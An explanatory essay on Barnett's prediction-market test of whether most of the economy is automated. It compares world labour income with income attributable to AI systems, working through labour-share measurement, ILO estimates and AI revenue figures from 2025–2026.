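# Has most of the economy been automated? Comparing the labour share with income paid to AI systems

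## What is the test, and which economic terms does it rely on?

The income test is a proposed rule for deciding when most of the economy has been automated. The test is met once advanced AI systems earn more worldwide than people earn by working. It compares incomes rather than counting jobs lost or tasks done. Matthew Barnett, who has written on AI and wages for the research group Epoch AI, set out the rule in a prediction market, where people trade on the answer to a question and the price serves as a rough estimate of the probability.

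The test comes from Manifold's question *If most of the economy becomes automated without us all dying*. The majority of the economy counts as automated if, "according to a credible estimate", labour's share of gross world product (GWP, in effect world GDP) is "less than the share of GWP paid to advanced AI systems". Barnett does not say whose estimate would be credible or what it means to pay an AI system, so both points are open to dispute.

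He does define an "advanced" system as one whose general intelligence reaches "the broad level exhibited by GPT-3", the language model that OpenAI released in 2020. Any current chatbot meets this standard, so the definition mainly excludes narrow systems. A welding robot or a chess program doesn't count, even if it beats every human at its one job, because it can do nothing else.

### Why the date matters

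Barnett wrote the income test for a prediction market, not as an economic statistic. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, has predicted that everyone will die soon after someone builds smarter-than-human AI, unless there are breakthroughs in safety first. Barnett wanted to know whether Yudkowsky would admit to being wrong if the economy became mostly automated and people were still alive. Once AI income passes labour income, Yudkowsky has 24 months to concede publicly, without ambiguity or sarcasm. If he says nothing, the market resolves to "no", and if every human dies within those 24 months, it resolves to "N/A". The market stays open until 2300. With 22 people trading in play money, the price has stood at 46%, which reflects their guess about whether Yudkowsky would concede rather than whether the economy will be automated.

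The test therefore has to establish when the economy became mostly automated, as well as whether it did. Suppose one careful economist dates this to January 2031, another dates it to January 2034, and Yudkowsky concedes in mid-2035. The answer is "no" under the first date, because the window closed two and a half years before he conceded, but "yes" under the second. Barnett's text also refers to the economy *first* becoming mostly automated, so the window would not restart if the economy later fell back below the threshold.

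In practice, much of Yudkowsky's two years could also pass before anyone knew they had begun, because the 24 months run from the event, not from the publication of an estimate, and economic statistics are published late and then revised. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the American national accounts, is among the quicker and better-funded agencies, but its *Gross Domestic Product 2nd Quarter 2025 (Third Estimate)* (2025) came with revisions to GDP and national income going back to the start of 2020.

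### A stricter market and an older bet

Barnett has a second question on Manifold, *Will we have near-complete automation of the world economy before 2035?* Machines must generate at least 90% of GWP, according to an authoritative economic analysis or a high-quality scholarly article. On most readings this bar is far higher than the income test's, but the two questions also measure different things. The 90% question covers any automated system that works "without continuous human intervention", so it includes the welding robot, which the income test excludes. The machines also need only "directly generate or facilitate" the value.

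One trader commenting on Manifold thought that the result depends on the word "facilitate", which seems right. Almost everything people buy today involves an automated system at some point, if only in the power grid or the payment network, so on a loose reading the answer to the 90% question might already be close to "yes". A stricter reading, based on who gets the money, would require nearly all the world's income to go to the owners of machines, leaving at most a tenth for everybody's wages. Barnett's second criterion does count the value that the machines' owners capture, but only as something that "also contributes" to the 90%. The income test is clearer because it compares one income with another, without a fixed percentage or the word "facilitate".

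The economist Robin Hanson had earlier offered two bets against an AI boom. In *AI Boom Bet Offers*, Hanson (2014) gave 20-to-1 odds that computer and electronics hardware, which made up 1.56% of the US economy in 2012, would not exceed 5% by 2025. He also bet, at 12 to 1, that labour's share of US income would not fall below 40% by the same year. On 1 January 2025 he declared that he had won. When he offered the bets, he conceded that software and world figures would have been better than hardware and American ones, "but these stats seem hard to find". Barnett's test needs such world figures. It also compares labour's share of income directly with the share paid to AI systems, whereas Hanson compared each of his measures with a fixed threshold.

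### Sales, value added and who gets paid

The phrase "share of GWP" depends on a few accounting terms, which are easiest to explain with a toy economy of two firms. In one year, an AI company sells $30 million of services to an accountancy firm, which sells $100 million of bookkeeping and advice to households.

| Millions of dollars | AI company | Accountancy firm | Whole economy |
|---|---|---|---|
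| Sales | 30 | 100 | 130 |
| Purchases from other firms | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Value added | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Pay of workers | 6 | 44 | 50 |
| Left for owners of capital | 24 | 26 | 50 |

Total sales, 130, are the economy's *gross output*. BEA's *Gross Output by Industry* (2025) describes it as an industry's sales to final users together with its sales to other industries. This total counts the AI company's 30 twice, once when the accountants buy its services and again in the price that households pay the accountants. *Value added* avoids the double counting by subtracting from a producer's sales the goods and services it bought from others and used up. The United Nations' *Introduction* to the System of National Accounts, the international rulebook for these statistics, treats value added as each producer's contribution to GDP. In the toy economy, value added totals 100, which is also what households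 spent. GWP is the sum of value added across all countries, with some adjustment for taxes on products.

Value added is also the total from which everyone is paid. *Labour income*, here 50, is what people receive for their work. *Capital income*, here also 50, goes to whoever supplied the other means of production, and appears in real accounts as profits, rent and interest. Karabarbounis (2023), in *Perspectives on the Labor Share*, remarks that the division is simple in concept but contentious in practice, partly because statistical agencies do not classify income the way economists do. The self-employed are the obvious difficulty. An Uber driver's earnings, for example, cover both the driver's work and the use of the car, but the tax authority sees only one figure.

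Labour's share of value added in the toy economy is 50 out of 100, or 50%. Its share of gross output is 50 out of 130, about 38%. Both are correct, but only the first is useful for the test, because the second can change when the amount of automation hasn't. If the accountants bought the AI company and ran it as a department, nobody's work or pay would change, and households would still spend 100. But the sale of 30 between the two firms would disappear, so gross output would fall from 130 to 100, and labour's share of it would rise from 38% to 50%. Labour's share of value added would stay at 50%.

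In real data the gap is larger than in the toy. American gross output in 2024 was $50.7 trillion, according to BEA, against a GDP of $29.3 trillion. The series for wages and salaries in BEA's *Gross domestic income* gives $12.4 trillion for the same year. That is 42% of GDP but only 24% of gross output. (Neither figure is the full labour share, since wages and salaries leave out employers' pension and insurance contributions and everything the self-employed earn.)

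Dividing employees' pay by gross output instead of value added can make an industry look far more automated, by this test, than it is. In DBnomics' *Shares of Gross Output by Industry*, a copy of BEA data, employees in US agriculture, forestry and fishing received 12.1% of the industry's gross output in 2025. Value added was 39.3% of gross output, and the rest was feed, fuel, fertiliser and other purchases. Employees therefore received about 31% of value added.

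Barnett's wording points to value added, because GWP counts only final goods and services. Karabarbounis puts "gross output" in the denominator of labour shares, but means GDP before deducting for the wear and ageing of capital, not total sales, as a reader might assume.

That other sense of "gross" also matters for the test. GWP is a gross figure, and on a literal reading of the test AI's income is gross too, so it includes the money spent replacing worn-out or outdated chips. If 10 of the AI company's 24 went on replacements, its net income would be 14. Labour income has no such deduction, so switching from gross to net would lower AI's side of the comparison and leave labour's unchanged.

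The difference between "national" and "domestic" product matters less here. In the 90% question, Barnett defines GWP as the combined gross *national* product of all countries. Gross national product assigns income to the country whose citizens earn it, while GDP assigns it to the country where production happens. The two totals should agree for the world as a whole, since income that leaves one country arrives in another.

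The national accounts have no line for payments to AI systems. Under the United Nations rules, a unit in the accounts must be able to own assets and take on debts in its own right. Households and legal entities such as companies and governments qualify, but AI systems do not. The share of GWP literally paid to AI is therefore zero, and would stay zero however capable the systems became. For the test to work, "paid to" has to mean income that people and companies receive because of AI systems, and anyone estimating the share has to decide which income that is.

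### Three shares that add up to 100%

Once somebody has made that decision, every dollar of value added goes into one of three boxes:

labour's share + AI's share + everything else = 100%

"Everything else" is the income from land, buildings, ordinary machines, ordinary software, brands and so on, plus taxes on production if the estimator has not spread them over the other boxes. In the toy economy, if the estimator credits AI with the whole 24 that the AI company has left after paying its staff, the boxes hold 50, 24 and 26. The boxes must not overlap. If the estimator instead took the AI company's full sales of 30 as AI's income, the engineers' pay of 6 would be counted as both labour income and AI income, and the total would be 106.

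The rule says that AI's share must exceed labour's. Write A for AI income in dollars, L for labour income and Y for GWP. The condition is

A/Y > L/Y

and since Y is the same positive number on both sides, it cancels, leaving A > L. For all the talk of shares, the test is a comparison of two sums of money. Nobody needs to know GWP to apply it, and a mistake of a few per cent in GWP alone cannot change the result.

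This holds only if the two shares have the same denominator, and published labour shares tend to use different ones. According to Karabarbounis's figures, American employees received $11.4 trillion of a $21.5 trillion GDP in 2019, or 53%. One of his two preferred measures excludes taxes on production and the income of unincorporated businesses from the denominator, which raises the share to about 62%. His reasoning is sound, because excluding income that can't be clearly assigned to labour or capital has the same effect as dividing it between them in the same ratio as the rest. But comparing that 62% with AI's share of GDP would credit labour with part of that income and AI with none. It is safer to convert both shares to dollars, using the same rules, before comparing them.

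With income split into these three boxes, AI can meet the test for "most" with less than half of the total. AI and labour are level when each receives half of what remains after everything else is paid. If everything else receives 40% of income, AI and labour split the remaining 60% and are level at 30% each. If everything else receives 20%, they are level at 40% each, and if it receives 60%, they are level at 20% each. AI would need half of the world's income only if land, buildings and all the rest earned nothing.

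In the 40% case, everything else still receives a larger share of income than AI does at the crossing. For AI to receive a majority of income, labour's share would have to fall below 10%. While labour's share is between 30% and 10%, the economy is mostly automated by Barnett's rule, even though most income still goes to something other than AI. A reader who sees the headline "most of the economy is now automated" will probably picture something different.

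It also matters where AI's gains come from. In the toy economy, labour's share is 50% and AI's is 24%, a gap of 26 points. Each point of income that moves from labour to AI closes the gap by two points, so the shares meet at 37% after labour has lost 13 points. A point that moves to AI from anywhere else closes the gap by only one. AI's share could therefore also reach labour's if AI received all 26 points that now go to the accountancy firm's owners, with labour's share still at 50%.

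Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) reports that in every canonical model of automation and growth, labour's share falls towards zero if automation goes far enough, because machines that can do everything people do, and outnumber them, will earn their owners more than people earn. This is the best reason to expect that the income test will one day be met. But a labour share near zero guarantees a crossing only if AI's share does not shrink along with it, so anyone applying the test has to estimate both shares. If landowners collected what workers lost, for example, labour's share could shrink for a long time without AI's share overtaking it.

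AI income can overtake labour income without anyone's pay falling. Suppose the toy economy doubles from 100 to 200, and everything else keeps its 40% share, or 80. If AI gets 61 of the remaining 120 and labour gets 59, the test is met, but workers as a group earn 59, up from 50. Wages could also collapse, which Barnett (2025) explored separately in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, but his rule for when most of the economy is automated does not depend on that happening.

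## How is the labour share measured, and how large is it now?

Labour income is easier to estimate than income paid to AI systems, because statisticians have been measuring it for decades. Even so, two published labour shares for the same country and year can differ by ten percentage points. To calculate the share, statisticians add up what employers pay their employees, add an allowance for the work of the self-employed, and divide the total by some measure of the economy's income. The first step is mostly bookkeeping, but the other two require judgement.

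### Employees and the self-employed

National accountants split value added three ways. In the version from Britain's statistics office, the ONS, employees receive compensation, corporations receive gross operating surplus (roughly, profit before depreciation), and the self-employed receive mixed income.

According to Karabarbounis, compensation in the American accounts includes wages, bonuses, tips, severance pay, benefits in kind and employers' contributions to pensions and social insurance. Mixed income is harder to classify because, like the Uber driver's earnings, it pays for both work and the use of capital.

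A hypothetical poor country has a GDP of $100 billion and 10 million workers. Three million are employees, who earn $30 billion in total, or $10,000 each. Seven million work for themselves, mostly on small farms and market stalls, and their mixed income is $45 billion. Companies and landlords collect the other $25 billion.

| How much mixed income counts as pay for work | Labour income | Labour share |
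|---|---|---|
| None | $30 billion | 30% |
| All | $30 billion + $45 billion | 75% |
| A fixed two-thirds | $30 billion + $30 billion | 60% |
| The wage of comparable employees, $4,000 each | $30 billion + $28 billion | 58% |

A self-employed farmer's income is partly pay for work and partly a return on the farm, so counting all or none of it as labour income would be wrong. The fixed fraction of two-thirds avoids both mistakes, but it is only a convention. The last row instead values each self-employed person's work at $4,000 a year, the assumed wage of hired farmhands and shop assistants. This estimate depends heavily on those employees being comparable to the self-employed. Using the average wage of $10,000, which includes civil servants and bank staff, would give the seven million self-employed a labour income of $70 billion. That is more than they received in total, and it would put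 the country's labour share at 100%.

*Getting Income Shares Right* (2002), by the economist Douglas Gollin, shows how much self-employment affects the measured labour share in poor countries. When only employees' pay was counted, labour shares ranged from about 5% to 80% of national income. After Gollin adjusted for self-employment, most countries fell between 65% and 80%. Capital had seemed to take nearly all the income in some poor countries, mainly because few people there are employees.

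How mixed income is counted matters much less in the United States. Proprietors' income, the American name for most mixed income, was about $1.6 trillion in 2019, while employee compensation was $11.4 trillion. Counting all proprietors' income as labour income, instead of none, would raise labour's share of GDP from 53% to 60%, compared with a rise from 30% to 75% in the invented country.

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), which publishes the official American labour share, uses a wage method. It assumes that proprietors earn the same per hour as employees in the same sector, according to the technical notes in the August 2026 edition of its *Productivity and Costs*. BLS counts the hours of unpaid family workers but doesn't estimate pay for them. The equal-pay assumption relies on data that are easy to get, but *Accounting for the self-employed in labour share estimates*, an OECD study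 of the United States, calls it simplistic and instead matches the self-employed with employees of the same sex and age group.

Karabarbounis objects to the wage method for a different reason. Many people accept a lower income to be their own boss, so if they also earned an employee's wage, they would be better off than employees. He prefers to assume that labour's share of mixed income is the same as its share of the rest of the economy. In the invented country, dividing $30 billion by the $55 billion that isn't mixed income gives 55%. This assumption is plausible for an American plumber, who works much as a plumbing company does, but less plausible in countries where the companies are mines and telephone networks and the self-employed are subsistence farmers.

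### Stock options and owners' salaries

Even employees' pay can be hard to separate from capital income. The BEA counts ordinary ("non-qualified") stock options as compensation when employees exercise them. Suppose an engineer joins an AI company in 2023 with options to buy shares for $1 million, and exercises them in 2026, when the shares are worth $5 million. The accounts record $4 million of labour income in 2026, although the engineer earned it over three years and much of it may be due to the company's good luck. If the engineer had instead received shares at the start and held them, the later rise in their value would be a capital gain, which GDP does not include.

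Owners who work in their own companies cause the opposite problem. A dentist who incorporates her practice might pay herself a salary of $100,000 and take another $200,000 as profit. The accounts then show the $200,000 as capital income, although she earned most of it by treating patients. Her choice between salary and profit depends largely on tax, and Karabarbounis warns that tax incentives can shift reported income between labour and capital.

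Neither problem is likely to change world labour income much today. But both could matter a good deal at AI companies, which often pay partly in shares and whose founders often still work there. If the accounts record a founder's earnings from work as profit, an estimator could easily count them as AI income.

### What to divide by

The choice of denominator can matter as much as the treatment of the self-employed. The table below shows the $11.4 trillion that American employees received in 2019 as a share of four different denominators, taken from the national accounts that Karabarbounis reproduces.

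| Denominator | Trillions of dollars | Employees' share |
|---|---|---|
| GDP | 21.5 | 53% |
| GDP less taxes on production | 20.0 | 57% |
| GDP less taxes on production and proprietors' income | 18.5 | 62% |
| GDP less depreciation | 18.0 | 63% |

The treatment of depreciation makes the largest difference to the measured labour share. Economists who care about inequality often prefer a net share, which excludes depreciation from the denominator, because money used to replace worn-out machines can't be consumed. Karabarbounis prefers the gross share, partly because statistical agencies have to impute depreciation, and any error carries over into the net figure.

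He also points out that depreciation has been growing because companies buy more software and computers, which lose their value quickly. This lowers the gross labour share even when workers' share of net income hasn't changed. AI chips also lose value quickly, so a boom in data centres could lower the gross share in the same way.

Some economists subtract investment from the denominator as well. In Karabarbounis's example, an economy produces $100 of output, pays workers $60 and invests $20. Labour receives 60% of output but 75% of what remains after investment. He rejects the higher figure because the $20 will earn its owners income later.

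The labour share also depends on how much of the economy is included. Including housing lowers it, because housing generates a lot of capital income and almost no pay. Labour's share in American real estate averaged about 8% between 1987 and 2021. Including government raises it, because the accounts by convention record no net return on government buildings and equipment. The corporate sector, which accounts for 50% to 60% of American GDP, excludes both housing and government and has no mixed income to divide. Its labour share is therefore one of Karabarbounis's two preferred measures, although the sector still includes incorporated professionals such as dentists.

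Each of these narrower measures has its uses, but the income test compares world totals, so it includes teachers, soldiers and farmers.

Countries also measure the labour share differently. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs describes an official labour share that leaves out the self-employed and divides by national income instead of GDP. The ministry concedes that leaving them out makes the share too low. In Ireland, multinational companies inflate GDP by booking profits there, so O'Shea, in *Estimating Ireland's Labour Share*, recommends a modified measure of national income for comparisons with other countries. This matters less for the world as a whole, because the shifted profits cancel out between countries.

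### The American figures

American workers received 52.7% of the output of nonfarm businesses in the third quarter of 2026, according to the December edition of BLS's *Productivity and Costs* (2026). This is the lowest share since the series began in 1947. The previous low was 52.8%, one quarter earlier. The share peaked at 66.2% at the end of 1960, according to the chart of the whole series in Phillips's Axios article, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (2026).

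Phillips's headline refers to national income, but the series covers only about 76% of GDP. It leaves out government, non-profit organisations, farms and the rental value of owner-occupied homes, but includes an allowance for the self-employed.

The quarterly figure can also move for reasons that have little to do with how much work machines do. The labour share equals unit labour costs (the labour cost of each unit of output) divided by the price of a unit, so it falls whenever prices rise faster than those costs. The August edition put annualised growth in the second quarter of 2026 at 1.3% for unit labour costs and 7.0% for prices. Over three months, that gap lowers the labour share by about 1.4%, or roughly 0.7 of a percentage point.

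Revisions also change the published share. The figure for the first quarter of 2026 has appeared as both 54.1% and 53.7%. Phillips's chart, which Axios published on the morning of 6 August, shortly before that day's BLS release, already showed 53.7%. The release put the second quarter at 52.9%, and its growth rates imply about 53.6% for the first. The 54.1% is therefore probably an earlier estimate that BLS had replaced before August. The August revision to first-quarter labour costs changed the share by less than 0.1 of a point, which is far too little to explain the gap.

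BLS then revised the second-quarter share as well, from 52.9% to the 52.8% reported in *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* (2026). In December it lowered its estimate of hourly pay growth in that quarter, which by itself should reduce the share by about another 0.1 percentage point. That is as large as the published fall between the second and third quarters. Revisions like these would not affect the income test while labour income is far above AI income, but they could change the date of a crossing if the two were close.

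### How large is the long decline?

The fall from 66.2% to 52.7% is 13.5 points, but it is measured from the highest quarter on record to the lowest. Karabarbounis estimated the American decline more carefully. He built six versions of the labour share and smoothed each in four ways to reduce the effect of an unusual first or last year. The table gives the median of the four results for each version, in percentage points.

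| Version of the labour share | 1929–2022 | 1946–2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole economy, mixed income split like other income | −3.0 | −6.5 |
| Whole economy, proprietors earn employees' wage | −13.0 | −9.3 |
| Without housing | −4.4 | −4.5 |
| Without government | −2.7 | −8.4 |
| With a return on government assets added | −5.6 | −5.1 |
| Corporations only | −8.2 | −7.2 |

All six versions fell over both periods, by between 3 and 13 points. Part of this range comes from the 1930s and the war, when the versions moved in different directions. In the first version, the labour share rose between 1929 and 1945, so measuring from 1929 understates the later decline. The version that assigns proprietors an employee's wage fell the most in both periods and is the closest to the BLS series. The official American figure therefore shows a steeper decline than most of the alternatives would.

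The versions agree much more closely about recent decades. Between 1996 and 2022, they all fell by 1.8 to 3.3 percentage points a decade. Karabarbounis pools every version and method and estimates that the labour share has fallen by 5.4 points since 1929 and 6.9 since 1946. He thinks technology is the most plausible cause, though other economists disagree.

The labour share has fallen in 13 of the 16 largest economies, all except Brazil, Britain and Russia. Karabarbounis finds that the average, weighted by GDP, fell by 5.9 percentage points between 1980 and 2019, but his data for that period cover only 27 countries, with about half of world GDP. His data from 1995 cover 57 countries, with 85% of world GDP, and show a fall of 2.6 points.

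### The global estimate

The main source for the global labour share is the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN's labour agency. Its latest figures, in the UN's *Reduced inequalities*, show that labour received 52.6% of world GDP in 2025, down from 53.0% in 2015. The similarity to the 52.7% for American business is a coincidence, since the ILO includes government, housing and farming and does not use the BLS method for the self-employed. The American share has recently fallen to a record low, while the UN reports a gradual recovery in the world share since 2023, as wages catch up with earlier inflation.

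The self-employed make up almost half the world's workforce, according to the ILO's *World Employment and Social Outlook* (2025), so the global figure depends heavily on how the ILO estimates their earnings. The ILO's *SDG indicator metadata* (2024) describes the procedure. For each country with enough data, the ILO takes GDP and employee compensation from the national accounts. It then uses household surveys to estimate what the self-employed earn from their work relative to employees, based on characteristics such as industry, occupation, education and age. This is the comparable-employee method from the invented country, with much finer matching. The ILO's *Technical annex* (2024), which describes a related estimate of men's and women's earnings, adds that the calculation is done for each person and corrects for differences between people who choose self-employment and those who don't.

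Many countries lack the necessary data, so the ILO uses regressions to predict the missing numbers from other facts about the country's economy and labour market. In the men's and women's estimates, if a country has data for some years, the model fills the gaps starting from that country's own typical level. If it has none, the model starts from the typical level for its region. To choose a model, the ILO hides some known figures and checks how well each candidate predicts them. It then divides total labour income across all countries by their total GDP, so a poor estimate for a small country barely affects the result, unlike a poor estimate for India.

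Labour shares for many countries are modelled estimates. The ILO economist Gomis (2019), in *The Global Labour Income Share and Distribution*, used household surveys from 96 countries, while the dataset the ILO released that year covered 189, according to DevelopmentAid's *Just 10 percent of workers receive nearly half of global pay*. Gomis also found that adjusting for self-employment changes the labour share by very different amounts in different countries, which is a good reason to distrust simple rules such as the fixed two-thirds. Figures for the most recent years are partly projections, even for countries with good data.

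Successive releases show how uncertain the result is. The 2024 row below comes from the ILO's *World Employment and Social Outlook* (2024).

| ILO release | Earlier year | Later year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 53.7% in 2004 | 51.4% in 2017 |
| 2024 | 52.9% in 2019 | 52.3% in 2024 |
| 2025 | 53.0% in 2014 | 52.4% in 2024 |
| Latest | 53.0% in 2015 | 52.6% in 2025 |

The ILO's first estimates had labour's share of world GDP falling by 2.3 percentage points in thirteen years. By 2024 it had revised away most of that fall. Its newer estimates have the share falling by only about 1 point between 2004 and 2019, and by 1.6 points between 2004 and 2024. The ILO also raised its estimate of the share in the late 2010s by about 1.5 points, nearly as much as the whole decline over two decades. It is fairly safe to say that labour gets a little over half of world GDP, but the next release might revise away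 a change of half a point.

New figures also arrive slowly. The next update to Our World in Data's *Labor share of gross domestic product (GDP)*, which republishes the ILO series for 2004 to 2025, is not expected until July 2027.

### World labour income in dollars

The income test requires turning the labour share into a sum of money, which means first choosing how to convert the world's currencies into dollars. The ILO states its sums at *purchasing power parity* (PPP), using conversion rates at which a dollar buys about the same amount everywhere, so a haircut in Delhi counts for about as much as one in Denver.

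World labour income, in PPP dollars, can be estimated from the values the ILO and the UN put on the fall in labour's share. In 2024 the ILO valued a 1.6-point fall at $2.4 trillion a year, which implies world GDP of about $150 trillion and, at 52.3% of that, labour income of about $78 trillion. The UN equates the 0.4-point fall since 2015 with $196 a year for each of 3.6 billion workers, or about $700 billion in total, which implies labour income of about $93 trillion. The second estimate is rougher because rounding has a large effect on a fall of only 0.4 points.

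Market exchange rates are better than purchasing power parity (PPP) for comparing labour income with AI income. AI companies buy chips and sell their services largely at world prices, so estimates of their income will usually be in dollars at market exchange rates. Comparing these estimates with labour income in PPP dollars would overstate labour's lead by at least a quarter.

The International Monetary Fund estimates that world GDP was about $117 trillion in 2025 at market exchange rates. With a labour share of 52.6%, world labour income would be about $62 trillion. This is approximate, because rich countries have more weight at market rates than at PPP, and their labour shares differ from the world's. With the 51.4% from the ILO's first release, the total would be $60 trillion. Dividing production taxes between labour and capital, as Karabarbounis does, would raise the $62 trillion to about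 $66 trillion if those taxes are as large elsewhere as in America. World labour income in 2025 was plausibly between $58 trillion and $70 trillion, with some further allowance for errors in the modelled countries and for owners' pay that the accounts record as profit.

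## What counts as income paid to AI systems, and how large is it now?

People earn roughly $62 trillion a year from their work, and the income test compares that with the income paid to AI systems. Nobody can pay an AI system directly, so this income has to mean money that somebody else receives for what the system does. When a law firm subscribes to Claude, the money goes to Anthropic, the company that developed it. Anthropic pays much of it to its staff and to the companies whose computers run the model, and anything left belongs to its shareholders.

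There are at least four reasonable ways to measure AI income. The first is to count everything customers spend on AI services, and the second is to count only the value added by the companies that produce those services. The third counts only the part of that value added that goes to the owners of AI capital, meaning the models, chips and data centres. The fourth, which gives the largest figure, is what people would have earned for doing the same work.

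### One sale, four answers

Suppose an AI lab sells $100 million of access to its model. It pays $60 million of this to a cloud company. The cloud company spends $10 million on energy and $5 million on staff, and keeps $45 million for the owners of its capital. The lab pays its own staff $15 million and keeps $25 million for the owners of its capital, which is mostly the trained model.

| Millions of dollars | Cloud company | AI lab | Both |
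|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 60 | 100 | 160 |
| Purchases from other firms | 10 | 60 | 70 |
| Value added | 50 | 40 | 90 |
| Pay of staff | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Left for owners of capital | 45 | 25 | 70 |

Customers spent 100. Value added is 90, because the cloud company bought its energy from outside. The owners of AI capital received 70. The accounts don't record what people would have earned for the same work. If they would have charged 500, AI income measured that way is 500, although customers spent only 100.

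The 160 in the last column counts the cloud company's 60 twice, as gross output did in the earlier toy economy.

The best figure for the income test is 70, because world labour income already includes the 20 that the two companies pay their staff and the wages of the power company's workers. But most published figures are for sales, because companies disclose their sales far more readily than how much of those sales goes to capital.

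### What customers spend

OpenAI and Anthropic were together earning about $105 billion a year in August 2026, according to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, Epoch AI, 2026). Anthropic accounted for about $65 billion and OpenAI for a little over $40 billion.

Both figures have risen since. Anthropic told American regulators that it was earning revenue at a rate of about $81 billion a year at the end of October, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). OpenAI's rate was roughly $50 billion a year at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Forlini's *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (2026). Together, the two rates come to about $131 billion a year.

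These figures are *run rates*, which extend a company's revenue over some recent period to twelve months. Forlini points out that the period might be a quarter, a month or a single day, and OpenAI declined to explain its method. A fast-growing company's run rate can be far above its sales in any year. Sacra, an investment research site, gives Anthropic's recognised revenue as $4.6 billion for 2025 and $33.2 billion for the first nine months of 2026. Adding the last quarter of 2025 brings the total for the twelve months to September 2026 to about $35 billion, less than half Anthropic's October run rate. GWP and labour income cover whole years, so $35 billion is the fairer figure to compare with them.

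The $105 billion also combines sales that companies count in two different ways. Many customers buy models through a cloud platform, such as Amazon's Bedrock, which sells Claude. If a customer spends $100 there and the platform keeps $20 (an invented cut), Anthropic books revenue of $100 and a cost of $20, whereas OpenAI would book only the $80 it receives. You and Bye warn that this inflates Anthropic's revenue relative to OpenAI's, and Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, First Read*, found the same treatment in Anthropic's October filing with the regulators. Anthropic's method is better for measuring what customers spend, provided that nobody also adds Amazon's sales of Claude. The choice doesn't affect value added, because subtracting the platform's $20 from Anthropic's $100 also leaves $80.

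Money also flows from the labs to the cloud companies. Anthropic has committed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's chips and cloud over the next decade, according to Fortune (2026). *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, reports that SpaceX, which also rents out data centres, disclosed an agreement to supply Anthropic with computing at $1.25 billion a month. That would come to $3.75 billion a quarter, or 22% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and all of it would appear in both companies' sales. An outsider can see this deal and subtract it, but Amazon's and Google's larger deals with Anthropic appear in the suppliers' accounts only as part of much bigger totals.

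The research firm Exponential View has tried to remove this double counting across the whole market. Business Engineer's *The Shape of The AI Economy* illustrates the method with Cursor, a coding tool built on other companies' models. When a customer pays Cursor $100, Cursor pays about $60 to a lab such as Anthropic, which pays about $30 of that to a cloud company. Adding up the three companies' sales would give $190. Exponential View instead counts only what each company keeps, so the total stays at $100.

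On this basis, customers were spending on generative AI at a rate of about $175 billion a year in June 2026, and had spent about $110 billion over the previous twelve months. The journalist 李 reports in *AI季度收入首超折旧成本，万亿美元算力豪赌步入回报验证期？* that Exponential View built the estimate from the disclosures and accounts of more than 1,000 companies, and left out China. You and Bye, who rely on the same work, say the market is approaching $200 billion a year. They also note that the Chinese companies that only develop models were each earning less than $1 billion a year, so leaving out China may not matter much, although its big technology groups also sell AI.

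Other published totals differ mainly because they cover different things. Dubach's *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue* compares several for 2025. Menlo Ventures, an investment firm, put American companies' spending on generative AI at $37 billion. Sellers' disclosed run rates totalled $100 billion to $135 billion worldwide. IDC, a market research firm, estimated the market for "AI Solutions" at $307 billion, and its rival Gartner forecast total AI spending of $1.478 trillion. The largest figure is 40 times the smallest. Dubach considers each correct for what it covers and attributes the disagreement to different definitions of AI revenue. An estimator for the income test has to choose a definition before choosing a figure.

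### Value added, and an island of AI

Sales figures leave out AI that nobody buys, however carefully an estimator removes the double counting. Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, start from the machines instead. (Korinek is at the Peterson Institute for International Economics and McKelvey at the Bank of Canada. Korinek also works at the Anthropic Institute, though he did this research separately.)

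They imagine that all the data centres and AI labs in the United States stand on an island, which imports its electricity and human labour from the mainland and exports AI services. The island's GDP, which they call "AI GDP", is everything it produces minus everything it imports.

Korinek and McKelvey estimate production from the electricity that AI data centres use. They calculate how many hours of each type of chip it could power, then multiply those hours by the lowest available contract rate for renting that chip. This values the computing in 2025 at $219 billion. Almost no data exist on how companies divide their computing between training new models and running finished ones, so Korinek and McKelvey assume an equal split. They value the finished models' services at 1.5 times the cost of the computing. The markup covers the return on the trained model and the software around it.

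| United States, 2025 | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Computing for training and research | 109.6 |
| AI services, at 1.5 times computing cost | 164.4 |
| Less electricity | −11.9 |
| Less data-centre staff | −0.4 |
| Less staff who build and run AI services | −11.0 |
| AI GDP | 250.7 |

Training counts as production because a trained model is a lasting asset. National accountants have treated research and development similarly since 2008. Chips add nothing to the island's GDP in the year they arrive, because they count as both an investment and an import of the same size, which cancel out.

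Korinek and McKelvey's "AI GDP" is close to capital income because, unlike ordinary GDP, it excludes wages. In the example of the lab and the cloud company, the island's GDP would be 100 minus 10 for energy and 20 for pay, or 70. Adding the two wage items back to their estimate for the United States gives value added of about $262 billion.

The estimate depends much more on rental prices than on the equal split of computing. If two-thirds of the computing had gone on running models, AI GDP would be about $265 billion. A 10% cut in rental prices would lower it by about $26 billion. The markup is harder to defend. With it, American AI services come to $164 billion in 2025, but customers everywhere outside China spent only $110 billion on generative AI in the year to June 2026, when the market was much larger. Unless the estimate is too high, companies must have given away or used in-house at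 least a third of the services, and probably far more. Korinek and McKelvey in effect assume that each of these unsold services was worth its cost plus 50%.

#### Why "real" AI growth looks so fast

Korinek and McKelvey's measure of AI GDP grew by about 145% in money terms in 2025, and by 2,658% when adjusted for quality. Falling prices account for almost all of the difference.

AI companies charge by the *token*, a fragment of text about the length of a short word. The price per token for a model of a given ability, judged by its benchmark scores, has fallen by about 97% a year, so a dollar buys 35 times as many tokens each year. Models have also given longer answers, using about 2.2 times as many tokens each year, so a dollar buys only about 16 times as many answers. Spending on computing to run models grew about 2.4-fold in 2025. Multiplying these two increases gives a nearly 39-fold rise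 in quality-adjusted output from running models. The overall figure is lower because training gains less from this adjustment.

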